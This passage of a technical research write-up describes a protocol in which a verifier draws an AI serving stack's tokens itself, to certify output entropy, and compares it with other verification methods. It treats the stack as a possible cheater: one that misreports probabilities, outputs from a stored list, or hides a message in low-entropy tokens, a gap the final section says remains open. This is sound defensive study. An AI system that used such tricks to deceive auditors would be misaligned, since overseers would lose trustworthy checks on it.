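The actual distribution *p* therefore equals *q*, so the KL divergence is zero. The average surprisal is now an unbiased estimate of H(Y | Z), the entropy that remains for someone who knows all the stack's secrets. In the running example, the 41.3 bits become a lower limit on the entropy itself, because there is no misreporting to subtract for.

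When the verifier draws the tokens, a stack that has to output strings from a list of 2²⁰ can no longer report 40 bits of entropy. If it reports a probability of 1/2 for each of 40 bits, the verifier's random draws soon produce a string that isn't on the list. To keep the output on the list, the stack has to report a probability of 1 for the next bit wherever only one listed string still matches the bits drawn so far. The total surprisal of a string then averages at most 20 bits.

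The stack can change its behaviour between sessions in response to what the verifier drew earlier, so the 400 outputs may not be independent. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales still gives the same 3.7-bit margin. The result then applies to the average entropy of those 400 sessions and does not cover later ones.

Knowing each output's exact probability also lets the verifier guarantee a level of min-entropy. Suppose the verifier keeps only outputs with a surprisal of at least 40 bits. Each of these had a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ before the selection. If a share *s* of all outputs passes, each kept output has a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰/*s*. In the earlier model with 171 two-option tokens, about 64 percent pass, so the kept outputs have at least 39.4 bits of min-entropy, compared with about 11 bits before the selection.

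### One draw from a top-20 list

Suppose the stack returns 20 tokens. The first four have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the other 16 have 0.0125 each. These add up to 0.95, so the verifier divides each by 0.95 to make them sum to one:

| Token | Reported | Renormalised | Range for the random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.421 | 0 to 0.421 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.421 to 0.632 |
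| C | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.632 to 0.737 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.737 to 0.789 |
| 16 others | 0.0125 each | 0.013 each | 0.789 to 1 |

The verifier then generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.70, the verifier picks C and records a surprisal of log₂(1/0.105), or 3.25 bits. The entropy of this draw is 2.88 bits. The verifier must generate the number only after receiving the list, because a stack that had the number in advance could reorder the list to put any token in the position it selects.

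The verifier has to calculate the surprisal from the renormalised column. The reported probability of C would give 3.32 bits, which is 0.07 bits too many. The excess is the same for every token on the list, and over 100 such positions it would overstate the entropy by 7.4 bits. The reported numbers don't need to be accurate, because dividing any positive numbers by their sum gives a valid distribution, and the verifier samples from that distribution. False numbers may make the text worse, but the calculated entropy will still be correct.

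### What drawing the tokens costs

Drawing 400 answers of 100 tokens each takes 40,000 requests instead of 400. Each request resends the text so far, which adds up to about 6 million input tokens for a 100-token prompt. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the total would be about $18 instead of $0.60. The waiting time may be a bigger problem than the price, because the requests for one answer have to run one after another.

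The verifier can make fewer requests by letting the stack write parts of the answer and counting those parts as zero bits. Z and the preceding text already fix these parts, so they can't reduce the entropy of the verifier's own draws. If each draw adds 2.88 bits, 16 draws add about 46 bits. The verifier can place its draws where the choices matter, such as in a block of import lines.

Drawing from a short list also changes the text, because tokens outside the top 20 can never appear. In the example, the list covers 95 percent of the probability. If that were true at every position, the original model would produce 100 tokens that are all in the top 20 only 0.6 percent of the time. With 99.9 percent coverage, the figure would be about 90 percent. A stack that returns log-probabilities for the full vocabulary avoids this problem.

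The method works only if the stack can continue from forced prefixes and return log-probabilities. If a reasoning model's reasoning is hidden, the verifier can't draw the reasoning tokens or send them back, and the model may reason afresh before each token of the answer. The proof still holds, because the hidden reasoning is part of Z, but the answer may be incoherent or its tokens may have almost no entropy left. In practice, the verifier needs to see the reasoning and draw it too, and then work out how much of the combined entropy belongs to the answer.

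The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it shows about *q* | Does it cover sampling? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation or fingerprints | It matches the known model | No | Weights and one pass per output |
| Reference-model tests | Nothing directly | Partly, but a long stored list passes | Weights and many reference samples |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | It comes from a committed model | Only if the stack can't choose the seed | Very slow computation |
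| Trusted hardware | It comes from the signed program | Yes, if the sampler and its random numbers are inside | Trust in the chip |
| Shared seed | It is close to the known model's | Yes, except for near-ties | Weights, a known sampler and control of the seed |
| Verifier's own draws | It equals *p*, whatever the model | Yes | Forced prefixes and one request per drawn token |

Drawing tokens during an audit doesn't protect users whose answers come from the stack's own sampler. To protect them, the software that delivers the answers would have to draw the tokens, and a party independent of the stack would have to run that software.

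### Drawing whole outputs with their probabilities

*A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018) studies how to do this for whole outputs at once, when a prover knows a distribution and a verifier can't sample from it. The protocol gives the verifier an output *x* and a number *p* that is supposed to be the probability of *x*. If the prover is honest, *x* appears with almost exactly its true probability, and *p* is correct.

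No protocol in this setting can ensure that *p* is also accurate when the prover cheats. Holenstein and Künzler instead guarantee that, in a precisely defined average sense, *p* is at least as large as the probability with which the verifier ends up with *x*. An entropy verifier needs exactly this guarantee, because overestimating *p* can only understate the surprisal.

Hashing makes such a guarantee possible. In a simplified example, a prover claims to have 2⁴⁰ equally likely outputs. The verifier picks a random hash function that turns each output into 30 bits, and asks for 1,024 different outputs that hash to all zeros. An honest prover should have about that many. The verifier then picks one of the 1,024 at random. A particular output can be the result only if it hashes to all zeros, which has probability 2⁻³⁰, and the verifier then picks it from the list, which has probability at most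 2⁻¹⁰. So no output can appear with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, however the prover fills the list.

The theory assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. A serving stack would need about a billion samples to find one output with the right hash, and about a trillion to find all 1,024. Pfau and Irving rejected their hashing trick for the same reason. Drawing the output token by token avoids this search because a language model already divides each output into small choices with known probabilities.

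### What the stack still controls

Although the verifier draws each token, the stack still determines the available tokens and their probabilities. It can put all the entropy into harmless tokens and use the others to send a message. The method guarantees at least 40 bits of H(Y | Z) but sets no upper limit on the mutual information I(Y; Z), so a long answer can contain both 40 random bits and a hidden message.

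If the weights are public, the verifier can prevent the stack from doing this by recomputing *q* at every position and drawing the tokens itself. The output is then a sample from the published model, apart from small numerical differences. But the verifier could then simply run the model without the stack. Combining the two steps is more useful when the model is private and a party trusted by both sides can check its weights while the verifier draws the tokens. Even then, the model may have learned to favour a particular library.
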